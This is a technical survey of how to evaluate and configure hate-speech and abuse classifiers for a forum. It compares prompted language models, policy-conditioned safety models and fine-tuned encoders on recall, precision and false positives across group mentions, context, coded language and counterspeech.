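Majumdar and colleagues used a much less even mix of examples, with 90 harmful posts (ten for each of nine kinds of harm) and 10 safe ones. They compared this set of past decisions with Bluesky's full policy. The table shows results on 1,000 random posts, of which 2.7% were harmful. Harm here includes pornography and self-harm as well as abuse, and many of the posts have images.

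| System | Guidance | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | Policy | 67% | 55% | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 | Examples | 67% | 53% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.6 | Policy | 58% | 31% | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 | Examples | 88% | 27% | 0.42 |
| Gemma 4 | Policy | 67% | 42% | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 | Examples | 92% | 31% | 0.47 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | – | 12% | 100% | 0.22 |

When given examples, GPT-5.6 and Gemma 4 caught many more of the harmful posts but also flagged more innocent ones. Gemma's false flags roughly doubled. Gemini's results hardly changed. The uneven mix may explain the extra flags, but the examples also replaced the detailed rules, so the experiment can't separate the two causes. The recall figures are also rough, because the sample had fewer than 30 harmful posts.

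The examples in this table were the most typical posts for each kind of harm. The researchers also tried choosing, for each new post, the past violations that resembled it most. This worked much worse because the models flagged too many posts, often as rude. The prompt would pair a harmless post about migrants with similar posts that all broke the rules. A team that selects examples this way should probably retrieve similar innocent posts as well.

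The order of the examples can matter because a model may lean towards the label it has just read. Alternating the labels, as in the mock prompt, avoids a long run of one answer. To check for this effect, the forum can reverse the examples, run the same test posts again and count how many posts get a different label. If many do, it can average the scores from several orders.

### Models that take the policy as input

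Meta announced an early system of this kind, Few-Shot Learner, in December 2021. It could start enforcing a new rule from a description of the policy and a few examples, or from the description alone. As an example of a post the system could catch, Meta gave "Does that guy need all of his teeth?", which is a threat but contains no violent words.

In August 2023 OpenAI described how it used GPT-4 to moderate content and improve its policies. Policy experts labelled a small set of examples, and GPT-4 labelled the same set from the written policy without seeing the experts' labels. Where the labels differed, the experts read GPT-4's explanations, clarified the policy and repeated the test. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 labelled about as well as lightly trained moderators but less well than experienced ones.

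General models such as GPT-4 can follow a moderation policy, but developers now also train models for the task. For example, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in 2025 in two sizes, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, and anyone can download the weights. According to *CourtGuard* (2026), the official format puts the policy in one message and the content in another. It also includes a setting for how much the model should reason. The model reasons about the policy before it gives a label.

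Several smaller models followed in 2026. *SingGuard* (2026) presents a model that must base its decision on whichever rules are active. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) put label descriptions into the input of an encoder with 0.3 billion weights. The encoder scored about as well on nine safety benchmarks as models with 7 to 27 billion weights.

Shieldstral, from the French company Mistral, has 3 billion weights and answers one yes-or-no question about each text. To test whether it follows the question, Calvi and colleagues paired harmful texts with a question about a different harm. For example, a text about a kidnapping came with a question about deliberate physical harm, and the right answer was "no". A model that only detects whether a text is harmful fails this test. Shieldstral's F1 was 91%, compared with 94% for the 20-billion-weight version of gpt-oss-safeguard.

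An early version trained only on public datasets caught 46% of the violations in a similar test, with a precision of 91%. Adding texts written to separate closely related harms raised recall to 95% but lowered precision to 76%. The final model, which blends several trained versions, reached 86% recall and 92% precision.

These results don't carry over well to ordinary social media posts. Most public benchmarks for such models contain conversations with chatbots, and harmful items are far more common in these benchmarks than on a platform. When Majumdar and colleagues gave Shieldstral the Bluesky policy, it caught 96% of the harmful posts in a random sample but flagged 34% of the whole sample, and only 7% of the flagged posts were harmful. The general Mistral model they compared it with caught 88% and flagged 10%. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on a fixed list of harms, did better with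 Bluesky's policy than with its own. Its F1 was still only 0.24, compared with 0.44 for the general model from which Meta built it. A policy in the prompt doesn't seem to fully override the effects of safety training.

### Hostile arguments without hostile words

A policy can ban implied attacks, but the model still has to detect them. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) tests this with 4,745 arguments that lead the reader to a hostile conclusion without stating it. In an invented example, a writer says, "A town should put its residents' safety first. Burglaries have risen wherever Lorvians have settled," and leaves the reader to conclude that the town should keep Lorvians out.

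The researchers tested how detection changes as hostility gets harder to spot. In the plainest version, the argument names the group. A second version refers to the group only vaguely, and a third reads like a casual post whose writer denies any ill will. The benchmark also includes 4,745 posts of ordinary hate for comparison. The general language models received a short policy covering calls for exclusion, with no examples. The table shows the share of hateful items that each system flagged.

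| System | Ordinary hate | Group named | Group vague | Hostility disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 systems | 76.8% | 43.5% | 32.9% | 21.2% |
| Fine-tuned encoders (average of 3) | 57.3% | 16.8% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| Safety models (average of 3) | 70.4% | 35.1% | 37.7% | 17.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.7% | 48.9% | 28.6% | 10.7% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion weights) | 97.4% | 73.5% | 56.8% | 42.0% |
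| GPT-5-mini | 91.6% | 70.4% | 49.4% | 49.8% |

The encoders missed most of the arguments even when the group was named, as expected of classifiers that rely on hostile words. GPT-5-mini did much better but still missed half of the two subtler versions. It was the strongest model in the test and dates from 2025, so these scores don't show what the best models of late 2026 can do.

The drop is partly an artefact. The researchers kept a post as ordinary hate only if most of a panel of 11 detectors had flagged it, and they then tested several of those same detectors. This raises the scores in the first column. The arguments in the other columns are also less certain to be hostile. When three annotators checked 500 sets, at least two could infer a hostile position in 85% of the arguments that named the group, 76% of those that were vague about it and 64% of the disguised ones. A model that always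 agreed with the annotators would therefore flag only about 64% of the disguised arguments, so GPT-5-mini's 49.8% is better compared with that figure than with 100%.

The main test also counted only misses, so a program that flagged everything would score 100%. Gemma may have scored high because it flags a lot in general. In an additional test, Su and colleagues mixed in matching arguments with friendly conclusions, such as that a group deserves protection. GPT-5-mini reached 72.6% accuracy and 71.1% macro-F1. If half of the items were hateful, these figures imply that it caught about half of the hateful arguments and wrongly flagged about 5% of the friendly ones. By the same calculation, gpt-oss-20b caught about 11% and wrongly flagged about 1%. The low detection rates therefore came with few false flags, at least on friendly arguments, which are an easy kind of innocent post. A sober article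 about crime and migration would be a harder test.

Su and colleagues argue that the models can recognise hostility and lack only the inference that leads to it. When they gave three small models the missing premise along with each argument, detection rose sharply. For Qwen3, with 4 billion parameters, it rose from 23.0% to 92.4% on the disguised version.

A simpler explanation for that result is that the model may just be flagging the added premise. In the researchers' own illustration, the premise is that the group harms the community. For the Lorvian argument, it would be something like "Lorvians make towns unsafe", which is itself an accusation. In the disguised version, where the post never names the group, such a premise would also restore the name.

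Two controls could separate the two explanations. One is to attach "Lorvians make towns unsafe" to the post about the welcome supper and see whether the models flag that too. The other is to give a hint without an accusation, such as "Consider what the writer wants readers to conclude." If the hint raised detection as much, the claim about inference would be much stronger. The hint might not do so, since gpt-oss-20b usually reasons before it answers and still caught only 10.7% of the disguised version.

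### Prompted and fine-tuned models on the same posts

Reviews differ on whether a few examples can replace training. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) concludes that few-shot prompting can make general models perform as well as fully fine-tuned ones. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) cites a comparison on 16 text-classification datasets in which fine-tuned encoders usually performed best.

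The next table covers three tests of older models. One is Gerritsen's. Another, *Transfer Learning and Lexicon-Based Approaches for Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, by Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and Bölöni, uses labels collected from GPT-4 in September 2023. The third, *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026), studies hate speech in Roman Urdu (Urdu in Latin letters). The AbuseEval prompts asked for an explanation. The last column shows how many posts outside the target class each system flagged.

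| Test posts | System | Recall | Precision | F1 | Other posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbuseEval, all abuse | HateBERT, fine-tuned on about 12,000 tweets | 62% | 66% | 0.64 | 8% |
| AbuseEval, all abuse | Qwen2.5, zero-shot | 65% | 45% | 0.53 | 21% |
| AbuseEval, all abuse | Qwen2.5, 24 examples | 65% | 49% | 0.56 | 18% |
| THOS, implicit hate | RoBERTa, fine-tuned on about 4,900 posts | 55% | 57% | 0.56 | 11% |
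| THOS, implicit hate | GPT-4, zero-shot | 46% | 33% | 0.38 | 27% |
| Roman Urdu | GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 81% | 68% | 0.67 | – |
| Roman Urdu | GPT-3.5, few-shot | 90% | 83% | 0.86 | – |

On AbuseEval, fine-tuning clearly won. HateBERT and Qwen2.5 caught about the same share of abuse, but Qwen2.5 flagged more than twice as many innocent tweets, even with 24 examples. (Recall and precision on AbuseEval again follow from the reported F1 scores. The Roman Urdu figures are probably averages, since the zero-shot F1 is lower than both precision and recall.)

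GPT-4 would work better for a moderator than its result on THOS suggests. The prompt offered three labels, and any implicit post that GPT-4 labeled "explicit hate" counts as missed in the table, although a filter would have flagged it under either label.

On the implicit posts in AbuseEval, prompting came closer to matching fine-tuning. Gerritsen also had the models classify tweets as explicit abuse, implicit abuse or innocent. For the implicit class, BERT fine-tuned on AbuseEval had an F1 of 0.20, and Qwen2.5 had 0.25 with no examples. BERT scored higher than Qwen2.5, at 0.29, only after training on another 21,480 tweets from the *Latent Hatred* dataset. All three scores are poor, and the test set has only 72 implicit tweets, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

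The Roman Urdu study found the largest benefit from examples. But Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, could not find a few-shot prompt that matched their zero-shot prompt on English datasets. Perhaps examples help most when the model is weak or the writing is unfamiliar to it.

Prompting is more competitive when a team has only hundreds of labels. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4, given a five-shot prompt, with encoders they trained on 400 to 800 posts. AmpleHate is an encoder method that looks for the target of a post and relates it to the context. The scores are F1 for hateful posts.

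| Dataset | Posts for training encoders | HateBERT | AmpleHate | GPT-4, five-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC (English) | 800 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| *Latent Hatred* (English) | 800 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| State_ToxiCN (Chinese) | 800 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| ProsCons (Chinese) | 400 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

With only a handful of examples, GPT-4 beat HateBERT trained on several hundred labeled posts on every dataset. AmpleHate matched GPT-4 on one dataset and beat it on three, so the training method mattered as much as the number of posts. A more elaborate prompting method, which has the model list the possible hateful elements in a post and generate arguments about each before classifying the post, also improved results on the English datasets. It raised F1 to 0.81 on SBIC and 0.74 on *Latent Hatred*, but needed about 2.5 model calls per post on average. Wang and colleagues don't report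 precision or recall, so the comparison can't show which system flagged more innocent posts.

Newer models can match classifiers trained on thousands of posts, even with no examples in the prompt. In tests by Su and colleagues, GPT-5-mini reached a macro-F1 of 0.80 on *Latent Hatred* with only a short general policy. Classifiers that other teams trained on that dataset scored between 0.76 and 0.81. The teams may not have used the same test tweets, and some of those tweets may have been in GPT-5-mini's training data.

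Edman and colleagues provide the clearest evidence about what labels add. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3 on 36 English datasets, about 650,000 examples in all, and tested it on 17 tasks from nine of those datasets. They also trained versions that each left out one test dataset. The first row below averages the five yes-or-no tasks on whether a post is hateful, offensive or sexist. The second averages all 17 tasks, most of which use more specific categories.

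| Tasks | Qwen3, zero-shot | GPT-5-mini, zero-shot | Qwen3, trained on other datasets | Qwen3, trained on all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five yes-or-no tasks | 67 | 75 | 73 | 78 |
| All 17 tasks | 50 | 55 | 56 | 70 |

On the yes-or-no tasks, GPT-5-mini did slightly better than a model fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of posts from other datasets. When the fine-tuned model's training data included posts from the test dataset, it led by only three points on average, and GPT-5-mini still beat it by ten points on one of the five tasks. On the full set of tasks, the fine-tuned model led by 15 points, but most of that lead disappeared when its training data left out the test dataset.

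Labels therefore seem most useful when they come from the same source as the new posts and follow the same definitions. Thousands of labels from another platform gave little advantage over a good prompt. The prompt may also account for part of the remaining gap. Edman and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to apply each dataset's categories without defining them, so the prompt lacked the criteria the annotators had used. A written policy would supply some of those criteria, and a few borderline examples would supply more.

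So the forum's first few hundred labelled posts are probably more useful for testing a prompt than for training a small encoder. Once the forum has several thousand labels made under its current rules, it can fine-tune a classifier and compare it with the prompted model at the same false positive rate.

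## Giving the classifier context from outside the post

On a forum, the reply "Bring more matches next time" is friendly advice to a neighbour whose barbecue would not light. In response to a report that somebody tried to burn down the Lorvian café but the fire went out, the same reply encourages arson. A classifier that sees only the reply gives it the same score in both threads, so at any threshold it flags both or neither, and no amount of training can change that. If the sentence appears in 50 threads and is abusive in two of them, the classifier makes the fewest mistakes by letting all 50 through, including the two abusive ones.

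### Ways to supply context

The easiest context to add is the comment that a reply answers, called its parent. An encoder can process the parent and reply as one text with a marker between them, or turn each into a vector so that the two can be classified together. In a prompt, the parent can have its own heading. The input also has to show which text to judge, because otherwise the system may flag a harmless reply for the abuse in its parent. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) gave language models a prompt that shows the earlier comment first and asks for a rating of the reply only.

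The classifier's input can include facts about the speaker and the target as a line of text, such as "The writer has mentioned Lorvians 40 times this week" or "The person addressed is Lorvian". These facts can help separate banter between friends from harassment by a stranger, or a reclaimed slur from a hostile one.

A classifier that reads only text needs a transcript of any words in an image and a description of the rest. Many language models can now take the image itself.

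The meaning of other posts depends on events or codes. "Hope the Lorvians enjoyed the number 14 bus" is a taunt only to readers who know that someone attacked Lorvian passengers on that bus last week. The training data for a classifier trained last year can't include the attack, so the operator has to supply background such as a news summary or a glossary entry.

### What the conversation adds

*Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) first measured how much the parent comment affects people's judgments of toxicity. Two separate groups of crowd workers labelled 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. One group saw only the comment, and the other also saw its parent and the title of the discussion. The majority label differed between the groups for 13 comments (5.2%). Nine of these were labelled toxic only when shown with context, and four only when shown without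 it.

That effect is large relative to the number of toxic comments, which was small. Workers who saw the context labelled 16 comments toxic, and workers who didn't see it had labelled nine of those non-toxic. A classifier that reproduced the context-free labels perfectly would therefore have caught only seven of the 16, or 44%. This figure is very rough because there were so few toxic comments.

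The researchers then trained classifiers with and without the parent comment on 10,000 comments that other workers had labelled in context. They measured AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. BERT scored between 73% and 76% with or without the parent. The score for Google's Perspective rose from 79% to 82% when the researchers pasted the parent in front of the comment, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 151 of the 10,000 comments were toxic, which left about 90 for training and 30 for each test. The experiment was therefore unlikely to detect a modest benefit, and BERT had few examples to learn from about how a parent changes the meaning of a reply.

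On news sites, showing raters the context lowered toxicity ratings more often than it raised them. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) had new raters judge 10,000 comments with the parent comment in view, then compared their ratings with the original ones, made without it. The share of raters who called a comment toxic fell for 24% of the comments and rose for 10%. One reply asked whether the other person was just revealing their bigotry and racism. Without context, 70% of raters called it toxic, but none of those who saw the parent comment did. The parent had accused newcomers of ruining their own country. Some of the changes may be due to the raters rather than the context, since different people made the two sets of ratings at different times.

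Adding the parent comment reduced Perspective's error only on comments whose ratings had shifted by at least 20 percentage points. Because most ratings did not shift at all, the benefit did not show up in the average. Evaluators testing whether context helps should therefore report results on context-sensitive posts separately.

The benefit varied in other studies. Brook and Markov (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, cite three that found gains. Two added news headlines and either earlier comments or usernames, which raised F1 for detecting hate by two and five points. The third gained six points at identifying the target. A fourth study appended earlier tweets to each post, which worsened the results. The five-point gain came from comments on only ten Fox News articles, so the headlines may have helped mainly by indicating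 which articles attracted the most hate.

In *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026) fine-tuned four encoders to detect hate speech in English and Danish replies and to classify whether each reply agreed with its parent post. They fine-tuned the encoders with and without the parent post as input.

| Encoder | Hate F1, reply only | Hate F1, with parent | Agreement F1, reply only | Agreement F1, with parent |
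|---|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Twitter-XLM-RoBERTa-base | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| mmBERT-base | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

The last two columns are the most informative. Agreement is defined relative to the parent post, yet seeing the parent raised the agreement score by at most 0.02. Some replies reveal their stance with words like "exactly", but the encoders also seem to have learned little about how the two texts relate. If so, the hate scores reflect the encoders' failure to use context more than a lack of useful context.

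Current language models interpret conversations far better than these encoders, but they can still make mistakes. Yue and Vance had Claude Haiku 5.5 rate 1.25 million news comments. It often treated "you" as a sign of hostility. For example, it labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Their figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 19% of harmless replies when given only the reply, and 27.5% when also given the parent comment.

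Those labels came from raters who had not seen the parent, so they might be unfair to a model that had. In a sample of 9,903 replies, raters who saw the parent called 1.2% toxic, compared with 7.2% for raters who didn't. Haiku flagged 31% of all replies when it saw the parent. If the sample is typical, at most about 4% of those flags would match the majority view of raters who also saw it.

The forum should therefore test the system with and without the parent before relying on it. The annotators need to see the parent, and some test cases should be pairs in which the same reply has opposite labels, such as the two replies about matches.

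### What background knowledge adds

Brook and Markov had a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, write a short background note for each tweet in the *Latent Hatred* dataset and for each of 10,995 memes, half of them misogynous. They then gave a small classifier the vectors of both the post and its note. In *Chinese Harm-Bench*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) added knowledge in the form of rules that professional annotators had written about violations on a large Chinese platform.

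*Classification is a RAG problem* (Willats, Pennington and colleagues, 2025) uses retrieval to find the passages of a long hate speech policy that are most relevant to a post, and gives the model only those parts of the policy. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (Wan, Li and Huang, 2026) studies coded Chinese reviews on Google Maps and replaces the codes with their plain meaning. The reviews are complaints about businesses, not abuse, but people write them in code for reasons similar to those for coding abuse.

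| Experiment | Measure | Without the knowledge | With it | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brook and Markov, tweets | Macro-F1 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 to 0.75 |
| Brook and Markov, memes | Macro-F1 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.79 to 0.85 |
| Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o | F1 for abuse | 0.83 | 0.82 | Not reported |
| Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 | F1 for abuse | 0.84 | 0.87 | Not reported |
| Willats and colleagues | F1 for hate | Not tested | 0.99 | 0.98 |
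| Wan and colleagues, GPT-5-mini | Error in predicted star rating | 0.68 | 0.55 | Does not apply |

On the tweets, the notes raised recall from about 64% to 69%, while the share of innocent tweets wrongly flagged stayed near 20% (these rates are estimated from the reported F1 scores). But with the notes, the classifier also flagged 187 innocent tweets it had previously passed and missed 158 hateful ones it had previously caught. One of the innocent tweets warned people what becoming a "groyper" does to their lives. The note explained that groypers are white nationalists, and the classifier apparently attributed those views to the tweet's writer. One of the newly missed tweets explicitly called for killing all Christians.

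The gain may be smaller for a stronger classifier. Brook and Markov kept the encoder's weights fixed and trained only a small network on top of it. Even with the notes, their system scored below encoders that other teams had fine-tuned on the same dataset without notes. They also asked Gemini to point out implicit meaning and sarcasm, so some of the improvement may come from its interpretation of the tweet rather than from facts about the world.

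For memes, the notes helped more, but Gemini scored 0.86 when the researchers just showed it the image and asked whether it was misogynous. A separate note seems unnecessary if the moderator can afford to run such a model on every image.

In the Chinese experiment, the rules helped mainly with violations other than abuse. GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.75 for illegal advertisements and from 0.78 to 0.89 for gambling, but it did not rise for abuse. The gains would probably be smaller on new posts, because the annotators added or changed a rule whenever a violation matched none of the existing ones, and the test posts came from the same pool. The innocent texts were also a poor test of false flags, because they came from a chatbot training dataset rather than from the platform.

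Willats and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the retrieval system, tested it on HateCheck, where it wrongly flagged 43 of the 1,165 harmless cases (3.7%). OpenAI's moderation service, restricted to its hate categories, wrongly flagged 23 (2.0%) and missed no hateful cases. The retrieval system missed about 17 hateful cases, judging by its recall and accuracy, although the paper's table lists 171. The researchers did not run the same model without the retrieved passages, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the retrieval contributed.

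They did show that editing the policy changes the decisions. They wrote new test cases about Trump voters, homeless people and furries (fans of animal characters with human traits). While the policy protected all three groups, the system caught 94% to 99% of the attacks on each. After the researchers removed one group from the policy, the system passed 97% to 99% of the posts about that group. But the edits also affected the groups still in the policy. With homeless people removed from the policy, the system caught 85% of attacks on Trump voters, down from 94%. With furries removed, it flagged 25% of harmless posts about Trump voters, up from 15%. A team that edits its policy should therefore rerun the whole test set, including the cases about groups it didn't change.

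One of the Chinese reviewers wrote "Newspaper eat", a translation of two syllables that sound like the Chinese phrase for "not tasty" said quickly. Given only a definition of coded language and a few examples, GPT-5-mini found 80% of the coded reviews with a precision of 69%. Coded reviews made up 12% of the dataset, but only 0.35% of the 5,391 restaurant reviews that the researchers read in full. If the test covered the whole dataset, GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged about 5% of ordinary reviews, and its precision at that 0.35% rate would be about 6%.

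Decoding the reviews brought GPT-5-mini's error in guessing the star rating close to its error on ordinary reviews (0.52). DeepSeek-V3.2's error did not fall (0.80 before decoding, 0.82 after), so something other than the codes probably caused its mistakes. Wan and colleagues did not test whether a glossary helps a model detect coded posts. They also assumed that every code was already known. Since 111 of the 184 codes appeared only once, a glossary compiled from old reviews would lack many of the codes in new ones.

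### Harm spread over many messages

Some harm is visible only across several messages that each look innocent. An adult who is grooming a child (building trust in order to exploit them) may ask the child's age in one message and their home town in another, and later suggest moving to a different app. Children ask each other the same things. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) collected exchanges like this that the gaming platform's filter had missed. In one, a few short remarks lead to an invitation to continue over "vc", a video call. These examples show that the filter misses some grooming, but they don't show how much it misses.

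Roblox built a system called Sentinel for this problem and released it as open-source software in August 2025. It compares a user's recent messages with examples of harmful and ordinary chat to find a pattern across them, rather than a single bad message. The number of cases such a system finds does not measure its error rates.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why combining messages helps and why it is not enough. Suppose five warning signs are each four times as common in grooming as in ordinary chat. If they occur independently, a conversation with all five is 4^5, or 1,024, times as likely to occur in grooming as in ordinary chat. But if only one conversation in 100,000 is grooming, the odds after seeing all five signs are

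1 / 99,999 × 1,024 ≈ 0.01

so about 99 of every 100 flagged conversations would be innocent. The real figure would probably be worse, because the signs are not independent. Children who ask a new friend's age are also more likely to ask where the friend lives. Such a system can choose which conversations a trained person reads first, but it shouldn't ban anyone by itself.

The evaluator should count conversations instead of messages and keep all of a user's conversations together in either the training data or the test data. The time of detection also matters, because a system that recognises grooming only when the adult proposes a meeting can have perfect recall on finished conversations and still be too late to protect the child.

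### What context costs

Conversations and profiles contain private information. To judge one message, the system may have to read what other people wrote. To find a pattern over weeks, it has to store their messages for that long. A line saying that the target is Lorvian records someone's ethnicity, perhaps on an outside company's servers. The forum can limit the harm by sending only the parent message, removing names and deleting the stored text after a fixed period.

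Longer inputs take more compute. In Dencker and colleagues' data, replies averaged 32 tokens alone and 84 with their parents. In Brook and Markov's data, tweets averaged 17 tokens and the notes 78, and each note also required a separate call to a language model. Retrieval adds a search before every decision, which can be too slow for live chat.

The added text can also be wrong. When Brook and Markov tried an older method that looks up names in Wikipedia, it attached a description of trump cards to a tweet about Donald Trump. Gemini's notes were better but not reliable. One meme used a picture of Bill Cosby to joke about drugging women. The note described him as a sitcom character and the meme as a warning against overindulgence, and the classifier then passed it. A note can become outdated when a word's meaning changes, as the meaning of "tugeges" did in Kenya. The forum should store each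 note with its date and show it to the moderator handling an appeal, because otherwise nobody will notice that the note caused the mistake.

Members can also manipulate context. Someone could write about a barbecue, wait for a neighbour to reply "Bring more matches next time", then edit the first post to describe the fire at the café. The system should therefore judge the reply against the first post as it stood when the neighbour replied.

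The forum can process less text by fetching context only for posts that seem to need it. Xenos and colleagues trained BERT to predict, from the reply alone, how much seeing the parent would change the reply's ratings. The 250 comments it ranked highest included clearly more that were context-sensitive than 250 random comments did. If the forum fetched the parent for a fifth of its replies, and its texts were as long as those of Dencker and colleagues, the average input would be about 42 tokens instead of 84. But nothing in "Bring more matches next time" suggests that the parent matters, so such a predictor would probably not select that reply for context.

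## Testing for new false positives

When a forum replaces its keyword list with a classifier, it stops flagging some innocent posts and starts flagging others. To count both changes, the evaluator runs both systems on the same innocent posts and records which posts each system flags. The posts that only the classifier flags are the new false positives.

The table uses invented counts for 10,000 innocent posts, 1,000 of which mention Lorvians.

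| Innocent posts | Both flag | Only the list flags | Only the classifier flags | List's false positive rate | Classifier's false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 that mention Lorvians | 20 | 30 | 100 | 5% | 12% |
| 9,000 others | 90 | 360 | 90 | 5% | 2% |
| All 10,000 | 110 | 390 | 190 | 5% | 3% |

The overall false positive rate falls from 5% to 3%, but the rate for posts that mention Lorvians rises from 5% to 12%. These posts are a tenth of the sample but account for more than half of the new false positives. Many people who write about Lorvians are probably Lorvian themselves, so the forum would silence some of the members it meant to protect.

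The total also depends on how the forum combines the two systems. If it keeps the list and adds the classifier, it flags every post that either one flags, including 690 innocent posts (6.9%). If it flags a post only when both systems do, it flags 110 innocent posts, but it also misses all the abuse that the list misses, which the classifier was meant to catch.

### Comparing recall at the same false positive rate

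The fair comparison is still recall at the same false positive rate, which here means lowering the classifier's threshold until it flags 500 innocent posts, as the list does. The evaluator should choose the threshold on half of the posts and test it on the other half, because a threshold that fits one sample exactly will fit the next one less well.

A classifier can treat groups unequally even when the overall rates are equal, so the evaluator has to recount the flagged posts that mention each group at the new threshold. In the example, 120 flagged posts mention Lorvians, and lowering the threshold can raise that number but not reduce it.

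F1 can't replace this comparison, because it combines missed abuse and false flags in one number. In *Don't Go To Extremes*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) prompted language models to find implicit hate, and the best F1 sometimes came with a large gap between precision and recall.

The weaker system can even have a higher F1, as happened in Hartmann and colleagues' audit of five commercial services. On ToxiGen, Google's Natural Language service caught about 65% of the hateful statements and wrongly flagged 39% of the innocent ones, while Perspective caught about 25% and wrongly flagged 1%. Google's service had the higher F1 (0.63 to 0.56), but Perspective had a much higher AUC (83% to 65%), meaning it was better at scoring hateful statements above innocent ones. If Perspective's threshold had been low enough to flag 39% of the innocent statements too, it would very probably have caught more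 hate than Google's service did.

### Group names and dialect

Some innocent posts resemble abuse. They may quote abuse or reply to it, name a group that people often abuse, contain a reclaimed slur, or use a dialect that classifiers associate with hostility.

Researchers noticed early that group names and dialect can cause false positives. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Dixon and colleagues (2018) found that classifiers labelled comments as toxic merely because they mentioned a group. Dixon's team released 77,000 template sentences, half of them toxic, to test for this. Sap and colleagues (2019) studied African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, and found that its features correlated more strongly with hate speech than those of what they called White-aligned English. A classifier trained on such data can learn to treat the dialect itself as a sign of abuse.

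Commercial services still made these mistakes when Hartmann's team tested them between March and August 2024. The table shows the share of innocent posts that each service flagged in four datasets. Civil Comments contains longer comments, while HateXplain contains short posts with explicit language.

| Service | ToxiGen | Civil Comments | SBIC | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7% | 8% | 13% | 44% |
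| Google Natural Language | 39% | 58% | 50% | 77% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 16% | 20% | 32% | 61% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 6% | 17% | 9% | 41% |
| Perspective | 1% | 3% | 22% | 42% |

Perspective's false positive rate ranged from 1% to 42%, depending on the dataset. A single rate in a vendor's documentation is therefore of little use to a forum unless the vendor tested on posts like the forum's.

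An average for a whole dataset can also hide a much higher false positive rate for one group. Google's service flagged 39% of the innocent ToxiGen statements overall. The test set included 400 statements about Jewish people, half toxic and half innocent, and the service flagged 385 of them. At most 200 of those were toxic, so it flagged at least 185 of the 200 innocent ones, or 92.5%.

Two of the researchers read 928 false positives from ToxiGen and HateXplain and sorted them by likely cause. Neutral mentions of a group and factual descriptions of groups together accounted for 22% of the false positives from Perspective, 53% from Google and 27% to 36% from each of the other three services. Counterspeech accounted for 6% to 9%, dialect for 1% to 7% and reclaimed slurs for up to 10%. These shares don't show how often each kind of post is wrongly flagged, because a dataset with few posts in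 a minority dialect will produce few dialect errors even if the service flags every such post. The two researchers also judged that 2% to 13% of the supposed false positives were hateful and had been mislabeled in the datasets.

The researchers isolated the effect of a group's name by replacing the name of a dominant group with that of a marginalised one and leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. The word "gay" raised the services' scores by 0.24 on average, enough to push many harmless sentences over a threshold, while "LGBTQ+" raised them by only 0.05. Sentences naming Latino people usually scored slightly lower than the same sentences naming white people.

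General language models can have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues gave three models a prompt with six labelled examples. LLaMA-2 and Mixtral often flagged innocent posts that named a group alongside a troubling topic, such as a news item about vandals and Black women in Maryland. Mixtral's recall on the *Latent Hatred* tweets exceeded its precision by 20 to 50 percentage points, depending on the prompt. GPT-3.5 was better balanced. None of the models was oversensitive on ToxiGen, whose innocent statements rarely combine a group with a troubling topic, so testing only on ToxiGen would have hidden the problem. All three models are now old, but a forum can still test a newer one on posts like the Maryland news item.

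### Counterspeech and quotation

People who answer abuse often repeat part of it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) examined 1,826 pairs of harmful statements and replies. The longest run of words that a reply shared with the statement averaged 3.4 words. Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Someone who writes "Lorvians are born thieves" uses the words to make a claim, while someone who writes "The idea that Lorvians are born thieves comes from an old play" only mentions them. Quotation marks would help a classifier distinguish the two, but people often leave them out online.

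The researchers tested several systems on hateful statements and on replies written by experts. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 9% of the replies and missed 20% of the hateful statements, while Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% and missed 37%. A HateBERT classifier trained on ToxiGen flagged 24% of the replies and 22% of the hateful statements, so it couldn't tell them apart.

They also asked GPT-4 directly whether each text used or mentioned the harmful words. Across hate speech and misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16% of the replies when it answered this question incorrectly and 5% when it answered correctly. Confusing use with mention may therefore cause many of the false flags, although some replies may just be hard to interpret in general.

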